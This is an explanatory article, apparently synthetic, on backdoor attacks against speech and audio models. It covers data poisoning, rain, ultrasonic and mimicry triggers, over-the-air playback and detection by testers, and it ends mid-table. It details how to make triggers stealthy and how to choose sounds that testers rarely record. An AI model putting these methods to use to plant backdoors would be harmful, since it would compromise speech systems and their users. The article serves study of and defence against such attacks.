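# Natural-sound and inaudible triggers in audio backdoor attacks: how they work, how well they hide and when they fail

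## How a backdoor is planted in a speech model

A backdoor is a hidden rule that a machine-learning model learns in training. The model's output changes when the input contains a chosen trigger, and otherwise the model behaves normally. Gu and colleagues described the attack for neural networks in 2017, using pictures of road signs in which a small square on a stop sign was enough to change the network's label. In an audio backdoor, the trigger is a sound or a property of a sound. The models at risk are those that recognise commands, transcribe speech, identify speakers or classify noises. Attackers usually plant the backdoor by poisoning, which means putting altered examples in the training data.

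A burst of static played beside somebody's phone gives the attack away, so researchers have looked for triggers that people ignore, such as rain or birdsong, and for triggers that people cannot hear. An experiment may answer only one of three separate questions: whether people notice the trigger, whether it works in a sound file, and whether it still works after a loudspeaker has played it across a room. All three depend on what happens to a sound between the microphone and the model.

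### From microphone to label

Many audio backdoor experiments use a task like recognizing the word "off" when someone says it to a device that knows ten command words. They take their recordings from a public collection of 105,829 clips, each at most a second long. *Speech Commands* (Warden, 2018) describes the collection, which covers 35 words and 2,618 speakers.

A microphone turns the changes in air pressure from a spoken word into a voltage, and a converter measures that voltage 16,000 times a second in Warden's files (a sampling rate of 16 kHz). One second of "off" becomes a list of 16,000 numbers. Software cuts the list into overlapping frames, typically 25 milliseconds long with a new one starting every 10 milliseconds, because the sound hardly changes in so short a time. That gives 98 full frames of 400 numbers each. A Fourier transform then calculates how much energy each frame has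 at each frequency.

The next step imitates the ear, which separates low pitches more finely than high ones. The textbook chapter *Phonetics and Speech Feature Extraction* gives the usual conversion from a frequency f in hertz to the "mel" scale of perceived pitch: mel(f) = 1127 ln(1 + f/700). The range from 0 to 1,000 Hz covers about 1,000 mels, while 7,000 to 8,000 Hz covers only about 138. Filters spaced evenly in mels therefore divide the low frequencies into many narrow bands and the high ones into a few wide bands. The software adds up the energy in each band, takes the logarithm of each total, and applies a last transform that condenses the result into a dozen or so numbers per frame, called mel frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs). They record the broad shape of the sound's spectrum, which depends on the position of the tongue and lips, and leave out most of the information about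 the voice's pitch. A classifier, usually a neural network, takes the grid of numbers, computes a score for each of the ten words and returns the word with the highest score.

MFCCs were the standard input from 1980 into the 2010s, according to the course slides *HG4052 · Speech Synthesis & Recognition*. Some newer systems use the mel bands or the raw samples instead. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reviews models in which an acoustic encoder turns the sound into internal features, a projector translates these into a form that a language model can use, and the language model produces the answer. Luo and colleagues count hidden acoustic backdoors among the risks of this design too.

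A trigger has to change the features for the classifier to learn it. A 20-millisecond click affects only four or five of the 98 frames. *Can You Hear It?* (Koffas, Conti and colleagues, 2021) found that longer triggers worked more reliably and attributed this to their affecting more frames.

### The sampling limit

The converter must measure a wave at least twice per cycle to capture it, so a sampling rate of R captures only frequencies up to R/2.

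A steady tone at 21 kHz is just above the range of human hearing. Audio sampled at 44.1 kHz, the rate of a music CD, can hold frequencies up to 22.05 kHz, so it keeps the tone. At a sampling rate of 16 kHz the limit is 8 kHz, and a properly built recorder removes the tone by filtering out everything above the limit before sampling. Without that filter, the tone is recorded as a 5 kHz tone, which anyone playing the file back can hear. By the nth measurement, n/16,000 of a second has passed and the original tone has gone through 21,000n/16,000 cycles, which is n whole cycles plus 5,000n/16,000 of a cycle. Whole cycles don't change the measured value, so the measurements are the same as those of a 5 kHz tone.

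Speech systems seldom sample at CD rates. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto (2026) give 16 kHz as the norm, which is too low to capture a 21 kHz tone. Koffas and colleagues used such a tone as a trigger, so they first had to convert the Speech Commands recordings from 16 to 44.1 kHz. The conversion could not restore speech frequencies missing from the original recordings, so the range between 8 and 22 kHz stayed practically empty apart from the trigger. A trigger this isolated should be very easy for a network to detect.

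### Poisoning the training data

Start with N clean pairs (x, y), where x is a recording and y its correct label. Training looks for the model F whose outputs F(x) come closest to the labels, with a loss function measuring the distance. The attacker takes P recordings, passes each through a function G that inserts the trigger, and gives the result a target label y*. Training then minimises one sum:

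total loss = Σ loss(F(x), y) over the clean pairs + Σ loss(F(G(x)), y*) over the altered pairs

*Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Li, Koren and colleagues, 2021) divides learning from poisoned data into a clean task and a backdoor task. Ordinary training does not distinguish between them, so the model learns both. The function G, which adds the trigger, can be simple. *Natural Backdoor Attacks on Speech Recognition Models* (Xin, Lyu and Ma, 2023) adds the trigger's waveform to the speaker's. The result is roughly what a microphone would record if both sounds reached it together, ignoring echo and any change the loudspeaker makes to the sound.

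The target label usually contradicts the recording. For example, the attacker might add the trigger to a clip of "yes" and label it "off". *Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks Against Speaker Recognition* (2025) calls this dirty-label poisoning. In a clean-label attack, the attacker alters only recordings that already belong to the target class, so every label stays correct. Xin and colleagues found that clean-label attacks require more poisoned examples.

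The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker has altered. *SpeechGuard* (Xin and Lv, 2026) gives it as P/N, but if the altered clips are added to the clean ones instead of replacing them, the exact share is P/(N + P), and 5% becomes 4.8%. Benign accuracy is the backdoored model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger, which means little unless it is compared with the accuracy of a clean model trained in the same way. The attack success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger for which the model gives the attacker's chosen output.

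In one experiment by Koffas and colleagues, 80 altered clips made up 0.59% of the training data. Their smaller convolutional network, which scans the feature grid for local patterns, scored 90.13% on ordinary speech without the backdoor and 90.14% on average with it, so an owner who tested only for accuracy would not have detected the backdoor.

Low attack success rates need careful interpretation. Koffas and colleagues computed the rate on the entire test set, which includes recordings of the target word itself. With ten words, about a tenth of the inputs then count as successes even if the model ignores the trigger. This baseline helps in interpreting a result from Xin and colleagues, who tried a 21 kHz trigger on Speech Commands at its original 16 kHz sampling rate. The attack success rate was 14.58% on a convolutional network and 2.45% on an LSTM, a network that processes the frames in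 sequence. A whistle reached more than 99.9% on both. The sampling limit had almost eliminated the ultrasonic trigger.

### Why a few examples are enough

Eighty poisoned clips among more than thirteen thousand can be enough to plant a backdoor, because the trigger is easier for a network to learn than the spoken words. Recordings of "off" differ in voice, accent, speed and background, and the network has to learn what they share. The trigger is the same or nearly the same every time and always comes with the same label.

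Experiments with images show that models often learn a backdoor faster than they learn from clean data. Li and colleagues poisoned a tenth of a set of small photographs with nine different attacks and tracked the loss during training. In all nine, the loss fell much faster on poisoned examples than on clean ones, and in six it was almost zero after two passes through the data. *BackdoorBench* (2024) suggests this happens because the poisoned examples all push the model towards one class, so their corrections add up, while the clean examples push it towards many. It also reports that with BadNets, the square-patch attack of 2017, the poisoned loss sometimes fell more slowly, though the network still learned the backdoor in the end. A defence that relies on fast learning will therefore miss some backdoors.

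Machine-learning researchers call such a rule a shortcut. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) points out that if every cloudy-day photograph in a training set had the same label, a model might well learn to predict the label from the weather. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) gives the example of a tennis ball in ImageNet, a large photograph collection, which acts as a trigger although no attacker put it there. It argues that, without strong assumptions about the data, a planted trigger can't be distinguished from a feature that was already there. Similarly, if one command appeared only in recordings made in the rain, a speech model could accidentally learn to treat the sound of rain as a trigger for that command.

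Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, exactly solved a model of a single artificial neuron with a linear part and a squared part. An attacker poisons a fraction p of one class with a trigger of strength A, measured relative to the natural variation in the data. The squared part has a weight of zero without poison, and a weight that grows as p × A² with it. On an input with the trigger, the squared part multiplies that weight by A², so the push towards the attacker's label grows as p × A⁴. In a neuron with only the linear part, the push grows as p × A². If the attacker poisons 100 times fewer examples, the linear neuron needs a trigger ten times as strong to get the same push, while the neuron with the squared part needs one only about 3.2 times as strong. Accuracy on clean inputs changes by an amount of order p², which is negligible when p is small.

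On handwritten digits, with 1% of one class poisoned and the same trigger, the attack success rate was 97% with the squared part and 15% without it. Seddik and Seddik tested no audio, where trigger strength would correspond roughly to loudness. They also offer their result as a mechanism for Souly and colleagues' (2025) finding that the number of poisoned documents needed to backdoor a language model stays nearly constant as the training corpus grows. The two results agree only partly, because under the fourth-root law ten times as much clean data still requires a trigger 1.8 times as strong. Both suggest, however, that a low poisoning rate does little to protect a large dataset.

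### Who could plant it

The weakest attacker can only contribute data. Koffas et al. and Xin et al. both assume an attacker who controls a few training examples and knows nothing about the model, and both identify crowdsourced collections as a way in. Speech Commands is one such collection. Warden gathered most of it through an open web page with no login, from volunteers who had seen appeals on social media. One session yielded 135 clips, more than the 80 in the experiment above.

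The clips were then processed in ways that make an attack harder. Software dropped the quiet ones, trimmed the rest to their loudest second and stored them at a 16 kHz sampling rate, which removes a 21 kHz tone. A paid worker then typed the word heard in each clip, and Warden removed every clip where the answer did not match the label. This check should catch a "yes" labelled "off". Only clips with correct labels and triggers at ordinary frequencies could plausibly pass both steps, although Koffas and colleagues suggest that malicious clips could evade any validation scheme. Warden wanted realistic recordings, so he did not reject clips for background noise as long as the worker could make out the word.

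An attacker who runs the training can do much more than one who only contributes data. Companies hire outside firms to build models because data and computing power are expensive, and such a firm can choose the sampling rate, features and loss, and skip the checks. Xin and Lv, whose defence first appeared in 2024, assume an attacker who has access to the raw data and controls the training procedure. Strictly speaking, the ultrasonic experiment also belongs in this category. Koffas and colleagues acknowledge that if the signal's sampling rate is below 42 kHz, the attacker would have to modify the whole training set, which someone who only contributes data cannot do.

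The remaining route is to publish a finished model and wait for others to adopt it. The attacker can start with a model that someone else trained. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) describes an early method, the "trojaning" attack that Liu and colleagues published in 2018. The attack builds its trigger around neurons that respond strongly and retrains the model on synthetic data reconstructed from the model itself. People who download the result have no training set to inspect. Builders of large audio language models may be especially exposed if they use someone else's ready-made acoustic encoder.

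### Neighbouring attacks and the first audio triggers

An adversarial example can also make a speech system misbehave on cue, but it doesn't involve a backdoor. It is an input that an attacker has altered, at the time of use, to exploit errors in a model that nobody has tampered with, so the attacker has to find an alteration that happens to fool the model. In a backdoor attack, the attacker picks the trigger beforehand and the model learns to respond to it during training. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) distinguishes backdoor attacks by their use of one trigger that is meant to work on any input and on any model trained on the poisoned data.

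Inaudible voice commands, of which DolphinAttack (2017) is the best-known case, exploit the microphone. The attacker shifts a real spoken command into the ultrasonic range, and imperfections in the recording hardware shift it back to speech frequencies before sampling. DolphinAttack can therefore succeed at a sampling rate of 16 kHz, where an ultrasonic trigger cannot. Because the model recognises the command correctly, checking the training data will not stop the attack.

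The triggers in the first audio backdoors were barely concealed. In 2018, Liu and colleagues mixed background noise into recordings and retrained a model to recognise the result as a word they chose. In 2021, Xu and colleagues used a random sound signal, and Zhai and colleagues attacked speaker verification with tones of set frequencies. Tang and colleagues stamped a pattern designed for photographs directly onto the spectrogram, the picture of a sound's frequencies over time, but Xin and colleagues object that such a trigger is hard to deliver once the model is in use. The noises and tones can be delivered through a loudspeaker, but somebody has to play them, and anyone nearby can hear that something is wrong.

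## Recorded everyday sounds as triggers

Xin and colleagues argued in 2023 that natural sounds such as rain or birdsong could in principle activate a backdoor, for three reasons. People hear ordinary sounds all day and ignore them, so the trigger would not seem odd. These sounds lie within the frequencies that speech systems record, so the attack needs no special sampling rate. They also occur without anyone playing them, so the backdoor can activate while the attacker is somewhere else.

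### Rain, whistles and bird calls

Xin and colleagues compared triggers made from open-source recordings of rain, a whistle and a bird call with random noise and a 21 kHz tone. The first task was to recognize ten words from Speech Commands. They discarded clips shorter than a second, leaving 22,384, and trained a convolutional network (CNN) and an LSTM. The second task, using the Eating Sound Collection, was to identify which of 20 foods a person was eating from the sound. For this they trained a small CNN that had been the baseline in a public competition. In both tasks they poisoned 5% of the training examples with a trigger as long as the clip.

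Each cell below gives the attack success rate, then the benign accuracy, in percent.

| Trigger | Eating sounds, small CNN | Speech commands, CNN | Speech commands, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean model) | – / 97.32 | – / 92.82 | – / 92.94 |
| Rain | 99.79 / 96.75 | 99.22 / 92.24 | 97.74 / 90.78 |
| Whistle | 99.19 / 97.53 | 99.94 / 93.02 | 99.97 / 92.42 |
| Bird call | 96.78 / 96.96 | 99.38 / 92.95 | 96.13 / 91.18 |
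| Random noise | 100.00 / 96.70 | 100.00 / 92.68 | 99.98 / 89.98 |
| 21 kHz tone | 99.79 / 96.81 | 14.58 / 90.88 | 2.45 / 89.54 |

On speech commands, the everyday sounds achieved attack success rates between 96.13% and 99.97%. Random noise was at least as effective, so the reason to prefer rain is that it is easier to conceal. Among the everyday sounds, rain reduced benign accuracy the most, by 2.16 points on the LSTM. The CNN with the whistle backdoor had benign accuracy 0.2 points higher than the clean CNN, which suggests that differences of a few tenths of a point are variation between training runs.

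The ultrasonic tone lowered the LSTM's accuracy by 3.4 points and produced no working backdoor. A likely reason is that the poisoned clips had lost the tone and so were ordinary clips with wrong labels.

Xin and colleagues give inconsistent sampling rates. Their setup lists 44.1 kHz for the speech commands and 16 kHz for the eating sounds, but they then attribute the tone's failure on speech commands to a 16 kHz sampling rate. They probably swapped the two rates in the setup. Warden's original speech command files are at 16 kHz, and a 21 kHz tone could hardly have reached 99.79% on eating sounds if those recordings contained nothing above 8 kHz.

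The advantage of everyday sounds over ultrasound also depends on how researchers prepare their audio files. *Towards Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against Speech Recognition via Elements of Sound* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes its speech commands as 16 kHz recordings, a sampling rate too low to capture ultrasound, yet it reports attack success rates between 95.32% and 99.33% for an ultrasonic trigger. Either the researchers raised the sampling rate first, as Koffas and colleagues had done, or the tone folded down into the audible range. An attacker who only contributes data can't count on either happening, but a rain trigger works without them.

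### How much rain it takes

Xin and colleagues then varied the attack on the speech commands, using rain as the trigger. With 2% of the training examples poisoned, the attack success rate passed 90% on both networks, and at 5% it was close to 100%. The LSTM needed more poisoned examples than the CNN.

A tenth of a second of rain raised the attack success rate above 90%, and 0.8 seconds brought it close to 100%. With the framing described earlier, a tenth of a second at the start of a clip overlaps only about ten of the 98 frames. A trigger that short suits an attacker with a loudspeaker, but real rain doesn't come in such short bursts, so the result doesn't support the idea that the weather will activate the backdoor.

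Xin and colleagues multiplied the rain trigger's waveform by a blend ratio before adding it to the speech. The attack success rate exceeded 85% at a ratio of 0.1 and was close to 100% at 0.8. A ratio of 0.1 cuts the rain's power to a hundredth, or by 20 decibels, but its loudness relative to the voice also depends on how loud the original rain recording was, and they give no signal-to-noise ratio. *Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks Against Speaker Recognition* (2025), which used the clicks of pens, keyboards and computer mice as triggers, specifies their power relative to the speech. Each click was set to the average power of the speech in the training set, with further tests at roughly half and twice that power. Clicks that loud are easy to hear, so they stay hidden only if people find them unremarkable.

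The clean-label version, which leaves every label correct, required many more poisoned clips. The CNN passed 90% once Xin and colleagues had poisoned 1,000 clips, or 5% of the training data, and the LSTM needed even more. All of those clips had to be recordings of the target word. If the 20,000 training clips were spread evenly over ten words, each word had 2,000, so the attacker must have altered about half of the target word's recordings, which is more than a volunteer could do by uploading a few sessions to a crowdsourced collection.

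### Ambience chosen for the place

An attacker who uses rain as a trigger is guessing that the model will hear it. *Opportunistic Backdoor Attacks* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) had already proposed choosing the sound more deliberately. According to *FlowMur* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2023), the central part of that attack is a strategy for selecting the ambient sound most likely to occur around the targeted system. The attacker mixes that sound into training clips, relabels them and waits for it to occur. The attacker doesn't need to bring a playback device, which might give them away.

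Bartolini, Stoyanov and Giaretta (2024) write in *Hidden in Plain Sound* that Liu and colleagues used general background ambience as the trigger, not a distinct sound such as a whistle, and demonstrated the attack in simulated experiments. According to Lan and colleagues, the only defence Liu's team tried was fine-tuning, which means training the finished model further, usually on clean data.

Cai and colleagues re-ran the attack under the name DABA (dual adaptive backdoor attack), with "left" as the target word and 1% of the training examples poisoned. They tested four networks on sets of ten and thirty command words. In all eight tests, DABA had the highest attack success rate of the six attacks compared, between 99.16% and 99.98%, and the lowest benign accuracy, between 0.72 and 3.07 points below the clean model. Cai and colleagues do not investigate why accuracy fell, but some ordinary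 test clips may have contained a similar sound and activated the backdoor.

Ten listeners also judged whether poisoned clips sounded natural, using five clips per attack. They rated all the untouched clips as natural and none of the ambience clips. This is some evidence against the premise that people ignore ordinary sounds, but it is limited because someone asked to judge a short clip listens for anything out of place, while a person giving a command in a noisy kitchen doesn't. The result still suggests that a reviewer who plays samples from the training set has a good chance of hearing the trigger.

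Lan and colleagues object that the backdoor in Liu and colleagues' attack may stay inactive for a very long time, since the attacker does not control when the trigger occurs. They also class the attack as one for a powerful adversary because it involves changing labels, which requires considerable access to the training data.

### One recording of rain or any rain

For real rain to activate a backdoor, the model has to respond to rain in general. Most of Xin and colleagues' experiments only test its response to one fixed waveform, which they add to each chosen clip, always starting at the first sample. A network could reach a 99% attack success rate by learning the peculiarities of that one recording, and it might then ignore a different downpour. Lan and colleagues note that they did not vary the trigger's position. Position should matter little for a steady sound like rain but a good deal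 for a bird call, which can come at any point in a word.

Only one experiment used a live sound. Xin and colleagues recorded people speaking while cicadas sang in summer, used the recordings as poisoned training examples, and report that the attack success rate stayed high. This is better evidence because no two stretches of cicada song are identical and the microphone picked up the voice and the insects together. However, they mention no control recordings made with the same speakers, place and microphone but without cicadas. If all the outdoor recordings in the training data carried the target label, the network could have learned the echo of the place or the characteristics of the microphone instead of the cicadas.

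More recently, Yun, Ronen and Sharif (2026), in *Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers*, used sounds such as a siren or a barking dog to attack acoustic foundation models, the large pre-trained audio models that other developers adapt to their own tasks. The attacker retrains such a model and publishes it. During retraining, the trigger starts at a random point in each recording, so that the model learns to respond whenever the sound occurs.

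The attacker can't know what the model will later do and so can't choose a target label. Instead, Yun and colleagues minimise

total loss = κ × (backdoor loss) + (benign loss)

where κ is a constant that balances the two parts. The backdoor loss measures how far the model's internal features for a recording with the trigger are from one fixed list of numbers, for instance all ones. The benign loss keeps the features useful when the trigger is absent. When a siren sounds, the features become nearly the same whatever anybody is saying, and any task that relies on them suffers. Yun and colleagues tried two foundation models, nine tasks and four triggers and found significant degradation across the tasks.

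They also required that the trigger barely affect a model without the backdoor. A loud siren might ruin any recording, so without this check an experimenter could count ordinary noise damage as a successful attack. In Yun and colleagues' attack, the trigger is an everyday sound, but the attacker still plays it.

### Accidental activation

A backdoor that rain can activate without the attacker may also activate when the attacker gains nothing, including while someone is testing the model. Xin and colleagues briefly note that common sounds such as rain activate the backdoor easily but are easier to detect, while rare sounds such as thunder activate it less easily but are harder to detect. They did not measure how often accidental activation happens, but it can be roughly estimated.

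In a hypothetical test set of 2,000 clips, 0.5% contain rain, and rain activates the backdoor 95% of the time. On average, 9.5 of the ten rain clips get the attacker's label. If the model would otherwise have classified all ten correctly, and none is a recording of the target word, this adds 9.5 errors and lowers accuracy by 0.48 percentage points, which is the share of clips with the sound multiplied by the activation rate. In practice the loss would be slightly smaller. With ten command words, about a tenth of the clips already contain the target word, and a model with 93% accuracy would have misclassified some of the others anyway, which leaves about eight extra errors, or 0.4 points.

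Overall accuracy would not reveal this. When a model's true accuracy is 93%, its score on 2,000 randomly chosen clips has a standard error of 0.57 points, which is larger than the 0.48-point drop. The tester would need about 11,500 clips for that drop to equal two standard errors, and would also have to know the clean model's accuracy exactly. With only 2,000 clips, rain would have to occur in about 1.2% of them for the drop to reach two standard errors.

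The test set might even hide the loss of accuracy if the developer takes it from a poisoned collection. Some test clips then contain the trigger and carry the attacker's label, so the model is marked correct when it gives that label. If these clips are as common in the test set as correctly labeled clips with rain, the apparent successes roughly cancel the errors.

Looking at the errors is far more informative. A model with 93% accuracy makes about 140 mistakes on 2,000 clips, or about 14 for each of the ten labels. Nine more under "off" would stand out a little, though some words are easy to confuse. Sorting the clips by background sound would make the problem obvious, because nine or ten of the ten rainy clips would be wrong, nearly all with the same wrong label. Even if rain made a clean model fail 30% of the time, nine or more failures out of ten would happen by chance only about once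 in 7,000 tests. But someone has to label the backgrounds or listen to the misclassified clips, and a developer who doesn't suspect a backdoor has little reason to do either.

Users might notice the backdoor sooner than testers. Someone who gives a device 20 commands a day, with rain behind 0.5% of them, would trigger the backdoor about once every ten days on average. But rain comes in spells, so on a wet evening with the window open, nearly every command would produce the same wrong response. Users might blame the rain for some time, since they know noise confuses speech recognition, but ordinary noise seldom causes the same mistake repeatedly.

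All these figures apply only if the model responds to any rain. If it responds mainly to the attacker's recording and only 20% of real rain activates the backdoor, the tester sees about two extra errors instead of 9.5. The attacker's chances of activating the backdoor from a distance fall in the same proportion.

A common sound can also weaken the backdoor during training, because clean clips may contain it too. If an attacker used rain to poison 1,000 clips in a set of 20,000, and rain occurred naturally in 0.5% of the set, the poisoned clips would outnumber the correctly labelled rainy ones by ten to one. If it occurred in 5%, the two groups would be about the same size, and rain alone would predict the label poorly. Bartolini and colleagues may have seen a similar effect when they attacked Whisper, a transcription model, with sounds from an industrial site. The sound of a hydraulic lift,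 played without speech, barely reached 60%, and they suspect that it was too similar to the background sound in their clean training clips.

How much accidental activation matters depends on what the attacker wants. Every activation is useful to a saboteur, and Bartolini and colleagues, drawing on Xin and colleagues, list confusion about the cause of the malfunctions as a further benefit. Yun and colleagues' backdoor would suit a saboteur because it can only degrade a model. An attacker who wants a specific command carried out at a specific moment gains nothing from accidental activations, and each one risks discovery. Such an attacker could make accidents rarer by requiring two sounds together.

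The best everyday sound for an attacker is common where the victim works and rare in the tester's recordings. Suppose a forklift's reversing alarm occurs in 0.05% of the test clips but behind 5% of the commands in a warehouse. With the same 95% activation rate, it would cause about one extra error per 2,000 test clips and about one per 21 warehouse commands. Liu and colleagues' strategy selects the sound most likely to occur near the target, but doesn't account for how rare it is in the tester's recordings. A defender can test the model with recordings from the place where it will be used.

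In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) used the victim's own voice as the trigger, which is always present when the victim uses the system. They retrained speech models to output "I am hacked" when given recordings of the actor Judi Dench, using two minutes of real speech and 18 minutes of cloned speech. They tested the models on real recordings from other sessions, so a model could not succeed by memorising particular clips. The backdoor activated on 90.2% of these recordings in Whisper-medium and 97.0% in Parakeet, another transcription model.

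Krčo and colleagues also measured accidental activation, which Xin and colleagues had not. For other speakers in the same collection, VoxCeleb2, the rate was 1.7% in Whisper-medium and zero in Parakeet. In Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, a language model that takes audio directly, the rate was 3.8% on VoxCeleb2. On FLEURS, a benchmark kept out of the training, it averaged 26% but varied greatly between three training runs. A developer who tested that model on FLEURS would probably have found the backdoor.

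## Artificial sounds made to resemble the surroundings

An attacker who plays a trigger while someone is speaking can't control where it lands in the recording. A model that has learned the trigger at one position may fail to recognise it at another. *Audio-domain position-independent backdoor attack via unnoticeable triggers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) presents an attack designed to work wherever the trigger lands. According to Lan and colleagues, it was the first such attack for audio.

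Shi and colleagues used a mimicry trigger, an artificial sound made to resemble an ordinary one. They started with a template such as birdsong and let the training process change it so that it activated the backdoor more reliably. A penalty kept the result close to the template. With rain or whistle triggers, the attacker instead picks a recording and uses it unchanged, and the model learns to respond to it.

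### Why position matters

A convolutional network slides the same small filters along the whole clip, so its early layers can detect a chirp wherever it occurs. Many networks then arrange the filter outputs in one long list and give each entry its own weight. If the chirp always occurs a third of the way through the clip, training links it to the attacker's label only through the weights for that stretch. Other networks average each filter's output over the whole clip before classifying it. Averaging discards most information about position, so a trigger learned in one place could work elsewhere without more poisoned data.

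At a sampling rate of 16 kHz, a 0.1-second chirp can start at 14,401 different points in a one-second clip. If the trigger still worked when the chirp was up to 50 milliseconds early or late, an attacker who played it at a random moment would be close enough only about one time in nine. Waiting for the person to speak hardly helps, because a command word lasts well under a second and the device sets where the clip begins.

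The obvious solution is to vary the trigger's position during training. Lan and colleagues tested this in 2023 with a recorded whistle. On ten English command words, the attack success rate was 36.17% when they trained with a fixed position and 56.65% when they trained with random ones. On Persian football terms, it rose from 25.76% to 56.33%. These rates are far below the 99.9% that Xin and colleagues achieved with a whistle, but Lan and colleagues' conditions were harder because they left every label correct and their whistle lasted for half of the clip instead of all of it.

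Lan and colleagues then replaced the whistle with an optimised trigger of the same length, again at random positions. The attack success rate reached 99.83% on the English words and 98.29% on the Persian ones, so most of the improvement over the fixed whistle came from shaping the sound. With triggers of only a tenth of a second, however, the whistle at random positions did better than the optimised sound. They attribute this to the whistle being distinctive even when it is very short, while a shorter optimised trigger has to work at more possible positions.

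Zhang, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Inaudible Backdoor Attack via Stealthy Frequency Trigger Injection in Audio Spectrogram*, had a similar problem with a much quieter trigger. Although they put it at various positions in the training clips, the attack still weakened significantly at positions the model had not encountered. They too eventually optimised the trigger together with the model.

### Training the trigger and the model together

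Ordinary training works out, for every weight in the network, which small change would reduce the loss. The same calculation can continue one step further back, to the 1,600 numbers that make up a tenth of a second of sound. Shi and colleagues used this to adjust the trigger and the model in the same training process, so that each adapted to the other. In simplified form, the process minimises

total loss = Σ loss(F(x), y) + Σ loss(F(x with d′ at time t), y*) + a × (representation gap) + b × (distance from d to the template)

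Here d is the trigger, d′ is the trigger after a simulated room has distorted it, and t is a start time that changes at random. The constants a and b weight the last two terms. The first two sums are the same as in any backdoor attack.

Because the start time is random, a trigger that works at only one position has a high loss at all the others. Training therefore favours a sound that the model can recognise anywhere in the clip.

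A trigger is much easier to detect in the silence before a word than in the middle of a vowel. Suppose the trigger has an energy of 1 in some frequency band. If the silence has an energy of 0.01 in that band, adding the trigger raises the total to 1.01, an increase of 20 decibels. If the vowel has an energy of 10, the total rises to 11, an increase of only 0.4 decibels. Speech features are usually logarithmic, so the network receives a large change during the silence and almost none during the vowel. Shi and colleagues therefore penalised the representation gap, which is the difference between the model's internal representations of the trigger inside speech and outside it. To reduce this penalty, the model has to rely on parts of the trigger that remain detectable under a voice.

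Keeping the distance to the template small is meant to stop people noticing the trigger. Shi and colleagues measured this distance on a time-frequency representation, similar to a spectrogram. Comparing the raw waveforms would be a poor guide to what people hear. For example, delaying a 4 kHz whistle by an eighth of a millisecond lines up its peaks with the original's troughs, so the two waveforms differ greatly even though they sound the same.

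A very large constant b keeps the trigger so close to the template that it gains little over a plain recording, while a very small b lets it drift towards whatever noise works best on the network. Shi and colleagues ran no listening test, and a trigger whose spectrogram is close to that of birdsong may not sound like a bird to listeners.

The remaining part of the objective is the distorted trigger d′, which prepares the model for playback through a loudspeaker.

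### Echoes in an office

Sound from a loudspeaker 1.5 metres from a microphone takes about 4 milliseconds to reach it directly. Sound that bounces off a wall and travels 5 metres in total arrives about 10 milliseconds later and, from the extra distance alone, about 10 decibels weaker. Many more reflections follow, and in an ordinary office they can take several tenths of a second to die away, which is longer than a 0.1-second trigger lasts. The microphone therefore records a longer, more blurred sound than the one in the attacker's file.

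Engineers describe this effect with the room's impulse response, the series of echoes that a microphone would pick up after one very short click. If h(k) is the strength of the sound arriving k samples after the click, the microphone records

r(n) = Σ h(k) × d(n − k)

where the sum runs over all the delays k. In other words, the recording is the trigger plus many delayed and weakened copies of itself. A computer can apply this formula with many different impulse responses during training, so that the model learns what the trigger sounds like after it has crossed a room.

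Shi and colleagues simulated such distortions while they optimised the trigger and the model, and tested the attack on speech command recognition and speaker recognition. For commands, they used Warden's Speech Commands dataset with a convolutional network, a recurrent network (the family that includes the LSTM) and a ResNet, which is a deeper convolutional network. The attack success rate averaged more than 99%, both when they added the trigger to the audio files and in the over-the-air tests.

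Other over-the-air tests have produced lower figures. Lan and colleagues trained their optimised trigger with recorded background noise but no simulated echoes. At 1 metre, the attack success rate on command words was 82.67% in a laboratory and 63.56% in a restaurant. They played the sounds at about 55 decibels in both places, against background noise of about 38 decibels in the laboratory and 50 in the restaurant. Benign accuracy also fell to 72.69% in the restaurant, so the noise was disrupting ordinary recognition as well as the attack. The attack success rate was above 79% for each of six people speaking live in the laboratory.

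Simulated echoes do not guarantee a rate near 99% either. Zhang and colleagues used them with a trigger quieter than the background noise and achieved just over 98% in files but about 81% over the air. A trigger that weak can tolerate little absorption or distortion by the room.

In 2026, Yun and colleagues tested a trigger without adding echoes to it beforehand. They played the one-second recorded sound at roughly the same perceived loudness as the speech, with the loudspeaker a metre from the microphone. The backdoored model's word error rate was 99.88% when they added the trigger directly to the audio files, 80.71% when one loudspeaker played the speech and trigger mixed together, and 82.74% when separate loudspeakers played them. A clean model's word error rate was about 25% in both loudspeaker tests, so the backdoor caused most of the errors. They conclude that a trigger needs no special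 preparation for playback. That may be true for a long, loud sound in an attack where any wrong transcript counts as a success, but a trigger that has to produce one particular label may tolerate less distortion.

Chen, Xu and colleagues studied how distortion on the way to the microphone creates a mismatch between the trigger an attacker plays and the one the model has learned. They then designed TrojanRoom, an attack that uses a room's impulse response itself as the trigger, so that speaking in a particular room activates the backdoor and nobody has to play a sound.

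### When a real bird sings

A model with a backdoor whose trigger imitates birdsong might respond to birdsong in general, or only to the changes that training made to the birdsong. In the second case, ordinary birdsong would not activate the backdoor.

A backdoor that responds only to an altered chirp should stay inactive until someone plays that chirp, so it would avoid the accidental activations that can expose a backdoor triggered by any rain. This specificity would also make one of the defender's better tests much less useful. Playing recordings of rain, birds and alarms to a model may reveal a backdoor that responds to a whole category of sounds, but the recordings are unlikely to include the one artificial sound that activates a mimicry backdoor.

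With a highly specific trigger, real birds would no longer activate the backdoor, so someone would have to bring a loudspeaker or take control of one nearby. Such a trigger therefore suits an attacker who wants a chosen command at a chosen moment, but is of little use to a saboteur who wants malfunctions to happen on their own.

The more closely a trigger resembles real birdsong, the harder it is for the model to tell the two apart, and the more likely a real bird is to activate the backdoor by accident. Testing a handful of recordings can't rule this out. Even if 100 different real chirps all failed to activate the backdoor, the true activation rate could still be as high as about 3%, which could mean regular accidental activations for a device beside an open window in spring.

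Yun and colleagues made their trigger specific using plain recordings. They trained a backdoor to respond to a beep followed by a bark and measured a transcription model's word error rate under several conditions.

| Sound played | Backdoored model | Clean model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.4% | 11.4% |
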